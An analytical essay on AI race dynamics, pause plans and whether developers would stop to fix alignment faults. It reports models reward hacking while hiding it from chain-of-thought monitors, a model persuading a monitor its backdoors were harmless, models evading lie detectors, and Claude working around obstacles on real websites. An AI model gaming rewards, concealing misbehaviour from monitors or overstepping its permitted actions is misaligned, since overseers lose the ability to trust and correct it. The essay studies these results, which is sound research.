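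For Plan C, which is the closest to Soares's scenario, *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of work by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, assumes a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead. The company should spend most of that lead on a pause, but by default it should start the pause late, once its AIs are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work. The AIs could then do much of the repair themselves. If they tripled the speed of the work, the 18-month delay in the earlier example would shrink to six months. But people have to understand the AIs' research well enough to check it, and Greenblatt and Larsen expect this to become the bottleneck.

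They are hardly more optimistic than MIRI about such short leads. They write that the most likely outcome of Plan C is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, and that real companies will probably behave less reasonably than the plan recommends. They see one advantage in poor security. If China advances mostly by stealing American models, an early slowdown by the American leader barely shrinks its lead, because China slows down too. This works only while the stolen models are still fairly harmless, so it would not help in the year that worried Yudkowsky.

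### The case against racing at all

*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* criticizes an older version of the idea, MIRI's plan from around 2013 to build a world-altering friendly AI. It argues that even if alignment had turned out to be easy, a small team could not have been confident that it had found every hidden problem. A sufficiently cautious team would therefore never have launched its AI, which made the plan pointless, and a team willing to launch would have been reckless. The plan would also have given a few people enormous power that most of the world would not have trusted them with, and it encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

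A commenter, arguing partly as devil's advocate, replied that a very bad plan can still be the best one available, because somebody would eventually build superintelligence and that project would have the same problems. Others doubted that MIRI had mainly been planning to build an AGI itself. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that the 2017 strategy described how a good outcome might come about, and that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI.

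The point about hidden problems applies to Soares's argument no matter who builds the system. A longer lead gives a team more time to look for faults, but the team still has to decide when it has found enough of them.

MIRI has moved away from hoping that a careful team will build AGI first. Bensinger explained in 2022 that its leaders thought AGI was coming too soon for their research to keep up and had no new direction they wanted to pursue. By the time of the argument over the 2013 plan, a commenter described MIRI as working for an international ban on AI, perhaps followed by a programme to enhance human intelligence. This follows fairly directly from MIRI's earlier premises, because if a safe project needs a lead of years and nobody has one, the remaining way to get those years is to stop everyone.

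AI 2040 recommends a negotiated slowdown instead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2040, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the learned numbers that make up a model. Yudkowsky wanted almost the opposite. A company in a race needs secrecy to protect its lead. Under a deal, companies have to be open so that outsiders can check that nobody is racing.

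If the deal failed, the old problem would come back worse. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A pauses software progress while computing power keeps growing, by about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. From this, Forethought calculates that a year of such progress could take about two weeks. No team could carry out one of Soares's redesigns in that time.

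### What a month of lead is worth

The lead of one to twelve months in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap is a planning assumption. By Yudkowsky's rule, a careful project with a twelve-month lead would finish first only if the corner-cutting path took less than two years. With a one-month lead, that path would have to take less than two months.

Public benchmark scores can't show how long the real leads are, because they cover only the models that outsiders can test. A company may have a stronger model it has not released. Two companies with similar scores could therefore be many months apart, and a company that looks ahead could be behind.

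A month of lead is also worth less once AI speeds up AI research. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) warns that this speedup could undermine efforts to proceed cautiously.

How much AI help shortens a lead depends on who has it. Suppose a company pauses when its rivals, at their usual speed, would need four months to catch up. If AI help doubles the rivals' speed, they need only two months. If only the paused company has such help, it still has the full four months.

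The same AI help could also speed up a redesign, and if it doubled the speed of both the redesign and the rivals, the two effects would cancel out. But AI may help less with work that is hard to check, which includes many of the repairs on Soares's list. A programmer can test whether new code runs faster, but has no reliable way to test whether an alarm catches every deceptive thought. If AI speeds up the rivals more than the repairs, each obstacle will use up a larger share of the lead than Soares had reason to expect in 2017.

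## Whether such discoveries require a redesign, and whether developers stop for them

A fault on Soares's list delays a team by months only if more training won't remove it and the team decides to remove it. People dispute whether either condition holds, and since 2025 the AI companies have supplied some evidence on both, much of it by accident.

### Replies to the list

Most readers who criticised Soares's post found it too hopeful or too narrow. One, for example, expected a team to have no plan at all. But another commenter, who liked the list's concreteness, called it "very off-target" for asking what the system's goals are, arguing that goals are "not a great abstraction" for the systems that developers are likely to get.

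That objection affects about a third of the list. Item (c) is about giving the system a goal, and items (d) to (h) depend on what the system or its parts are pursuing. Alarms (a), forbidden topics (b), transparency (k) and resistance to trickery (p) would be just as hard to add to a system that had habits but no goals.

Soares partly agrees with the commenter, since he expects early AI minds to be a mess with no clear goal. But in his 2023 post for MIRI he adds that a fully superintelligent AI will probably have organised itself around a particular goal, and that by then it won't let anyone change it. Developers would therefore have to work while there is still no clear goal to work on. He also complains that when he asks how to build an AI that maximises diamonds, people propose training that might make it care a little about diamonds in some contexts, which he thinks sheds little light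 on the problem.

### Whether more training would do

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April 2026) quotes Soares's "spaghetti-code" passage and tentatively disagrees with it. The author thinks alignment training is reasonably likely to make a model helpful and honest and keep it that way, provided the training continues alongside whatever else the model is learning. The main evidence is that today's language models already behave well in most contexts, though the author concedes that they also oversell unfinished work, play down problems and cheat on some tasks. The author expects that training out these habits is more likely to produce real alignment than hidden scheming.

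Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, objected that this kind of training works only while a model stays close to the human text it first learned from. If everyone who ever wrote "I'm going to be honest" had then lied, training a model to describe itself as honest would teach it to lie. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to need continual learning, which would take it further and further from that text. Developers could instead have a fixed judge grade the model's behaviour, but a strong learner would find ways to fool the judge, and a weak correction would eventually be too small to pull the model back. The author replied that people keep learning all their lives without losing their values, because they mostly learn to serve those values.

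The two are partly talking about different systems. DeepAI's present, faulty system may be similar enough to today's models for more training to help. Byrnes's objection matters more once that system starts improving itself, because a repair made by training might not last, and evidence from current models can't settle whether it would.

### Whether AGI can be built like a spacecraft

According to the comment that set out MIRI's position under the list, AI developers should also work more like NASA and less like the rest of machine learning, and a developer probably needs to have spent years steering towards designs that are relatively easy to align.

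One objection is that spacecraft engineers start from an exact specification. For example, a sensor has to output a measurement every so many milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise. Nobody can write a comparable specification for an AGI that is supposed to found and run companies, because much of its value would come from doing things its owners hadn't thought of. Jeff Bezos couldn't have specified in 1994 how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed.

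One alignment researcher, who used to work alongside engineers of spacecraft sensors and missile guidance, accepts this but still thinks AGI needs engineering of that standard, because developers can't safely test an AGI in the conditions where it will matter. A car that is 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track may fail at high speed in cold rain. More laps of the track won't reveal this, and predicting it requires understanding why the car works.

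A critic replied that developers could apply strict methods to narrower tasks, such as making a language model resist one kind of hack 99.99 per cent of the time. That would be useful, especially for item (p), but it would still make the model reliable only under known conditions. After years of work, nobody has built a language model that outsiders can't jailbreak (talk into breaking its rules).

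The argument gives a good reason to distrust repairs made by training, because training corrects behaviour in the situations the trainers thought to include. It is much weaker as a plan. The researcher who defends the spacecraft standard admits not knowing how anyone would meet it for AGI.

### What happens when developers penalise bad thoughts

Soares predicted in his preface that a team with only one method for seeing inside its system would train against that method and lose the ability to see inside. Developers have since run versions of this experiment, mostly on the chain of thought.

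In 2025 OpenAI researchers trained a model on coding tasks while a second model, the monitor, checked its reasoning for reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning the reward by a trick, such as making the tests pass without writing the program they were supposed to check. The training penalised the model for reasoning that revealed a hack. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the model learned to hack without making it obvious in its reasoning.

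Josh Levy, a commenter on the experiment, thought its design had made this outcome likely. The monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its code edits, so the model only had to avoid mentioning a hack in its reasoning and didn't need to disguise it in the code. The researchers had withheld the edits from the monitor to study pressure on the reasoning alone. If the monitor had seen both, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the hack in both places.

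*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, found that OpenAI's advice to train only against monitors that never see the chain of thought is not enough. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Because the answer follows from the reasoning, innocent reasoning also makes an innocent answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces innocent reasoning. The researchers tested two countermeasures, which together gave a better combination of readable reasoning and task performance than ordinary training. Both are changes to the training method, so this particular fault did not require a new kind of system.

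Google found the original problem in one of its own training runs, where the process that set the reward had access to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
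| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run without that access, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so it is fairly clear that the pressure on the reasoning caused them to stop in the other run.

A team monitoring only the model's words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks instead rose in line with the features of the solutions, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Soares's warning about removing symptoms describes this well, though most of the hacks were still visible to the team.

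A paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, whose abstract the April 2026 post reproduces, helps explain the pattern. They divide the reward into one part that depends on the model's final output and another that depends on its reasoning. The reasoning becomes less informative when the two parts conflict, but should stay as readable as before or become more so when they are independent or aligned. In the OpenAI and Google runs, a successful hack could still earn a reward, while the training discouraged the model from talking about it. One remedy is to repair the tests so that the hack no longer earns a reward. This addresses the cause without rebuilding the model, although someone first has to find every test that can be tricked.

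### When training against a detector works

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also collects more encouraging results. Anthropic researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden backdoors into code while avoiding detection. Against a monitor that saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors. Against a monitor that also saw the reasoning, it used the reasoning to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless. When it faced both monitors at once, its reasoning no longer helped it succeed without alerting the one that could read it.

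The research group FAR trained models against a lie detector that is closer to the tool in Soares's preface because it reads the models' internal activity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies, one training method produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85 per cent of the time. Models lied less than 25 per cent of the time when the detector caught more than about 80 per cent of lies, when the training kept them close to an honest original, or when the researchers used a different training method.

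In another FAR experiment, models that hacked coding tests sometimes shifted their internal representations until the detector stopped responding, much as Soares had predicted. A strong enough penalty, combined with a strong pull towards the original model, produced honest models instead. DeepAI, however, might never have had an honest model to pull towards.

A team could avoid the problem by using its detector only to test finished models. In an example from Matt MacDermott, whose argument the post summarises, 90 per cent of training attempts produce a misaligned AI, and a test passes 90 per cent of aligned AIs and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones. If the test is easy to get around and the team trains against it, the chance of an aligned result stays at about 10 per cent. If the team instead discards every model that fails and tries again, a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance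 of being aligned.

MacDermott's safer method takes more time. Only 18 per cent of attempts would pass, so the team should expect to need between five and six. If each attempt took a month, which is an invented figure, the team would need about five and a half months to get a model with even odds of being aligned. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise the chance to 90 per cent but double the expected number of attempts to about eleven. Soares's list of remedies also includes "retrain", so a team can need many months even when nothing has to be redesigned.

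These results are mainly relevant to the alarms in item (a), the blocked strategies in item (b), and Soares's warning about symptoms. They are slightly relevant to item (c), since reward hacking is a small example of a system pursuing something its developers didn't want. They don't test whether a team could attach a chosen concept to a system's goals, limit every optimising process inside it, or separate its parts without breaking them. They also don't test the faults in item (l), which appear only as the system becomes more capable.

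### Errors that companies found in their own training

It is harder to test whether a company would stop for such a discovery, because few companies have announced one. In the closest cases so far, developers damaged, or may have damaged, their own ability to see a model's reasoning.

Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the reward signal in about 8 per cent of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error of the same kind had also affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether to avoid such exposure with the older Opus 4.

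Soares expected finding a fault to be only part of the difficulty, but in this case Anthropic had trouble finding the faults. Redwood Research estimates that somebody could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that one person could have built a reasonably reliable check in a couple of weeks. Its suggestion of inspecting 100 random samples makes sense. If 8 per cent of samples are faulty, the chance of finding none among 100 is about one in 4,000. The same inspection would have had less than a one per cent chance of catching the smaller error.

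Repairing the models could be harder. If developers use an affected model's reasoning to start training the next model, that model may learn to leave things out too. A thorough repair might then have to go back several generations, which would be much more like one of Soares's redesigns.

Anthropic described the smaller error in the system card for Opus 4.6, the report that accompanies a model's release, so it released the model knowing about the error. It disclosed the larger one in a risk update on Mythos. Redwood Research mentions no retraining or delay in either case, and criticizes Anthropic for not fixing its process after the first error. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's safety case relied little on the chain of thought, and doubts that the incidents are typical of how the company handles more central safety work.

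OpenAI made a similar mistake. It built a system to detect when graders had seen a model's reasoning, scanned its earlier training runs, and found that this had happened in 1.5 per cent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It did not rerun that model's training, but it did rerun the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the model's score for readable reasoning was unchanged. The rerun only measured the damage, but it shows that a company will sometimes repeat a training run to answer a safety question.

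Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that the harm was small. The reviewer puts the chance that the models learned to leave out signs of power-seeking or something similarly worrying at roughly 3 per cent. If a model mentioned such goals in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be only 15 in every million attempts overall, too few for OpenAI's measurements to detect. But if the whole run covered ten trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), those attempts would contain 150 million of them. The reviewer thinks that could be enough to teach the model not to mention such goals.

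The companies had an easier decision than DeepAI would. They thought their models were not yet dangerous and the damage was probably slight, so releasing them was at least defensible. A team that caught its system planning to kill everyone would have a much stronger reason to stop. But Bronson Schoen, in a comment quoted in the April 2026 post, expects developers to use any helpful technique until somebody proves that it hides misbehaviour. He thinks they should instead have to show that it doesn't before they use it. If Schoen is right about what developers will do, a company that saw only ambiguous signs of trouble would carry on, and most of the faults on Soares's list would probably look ambiguous at first.

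Industry guidance would not force a stop either, because the Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) includes no remedy for developers who accidentally train a model's reasoning to "look nice".

### Promises to pause

A company could decide in advance by promising to stop under stated conditions. Anthropic had committed to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but it dropped those commitments in February 2026. The argument for dropping them is based on what Karnofsky calls "inaction risk", the danger of leaving AI development to someone less careful.

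Critics see the decision as evidence that Anthropic had given in to competition. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited it among its reasons for organising a public statement against Anthropic in November 2026, which accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Cheng makes the smaller point that Anthropic's public roadmap of high-priority safety goals contains none for alignment. Neither criticism proves that Anthropic would run a system it knew to be hostile. But a promise to pause matters most when stopping is expensive and the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic would now have to decide whether to pause under pressure from investors and rivals.

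In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around an obstacle when it should have given up, though the company considered the effects minimal. This supports Soares's assumption to some extent, because a developer found a fault and accepted a restriction on its own work before anyone had suffered serious harm. But cutting off the internet only removes the opportunity to misbehave. Changing Claude's tendency to work around obstacles would take further training or a redesign. The suspension also didn't require Anthropic to postpone a model.
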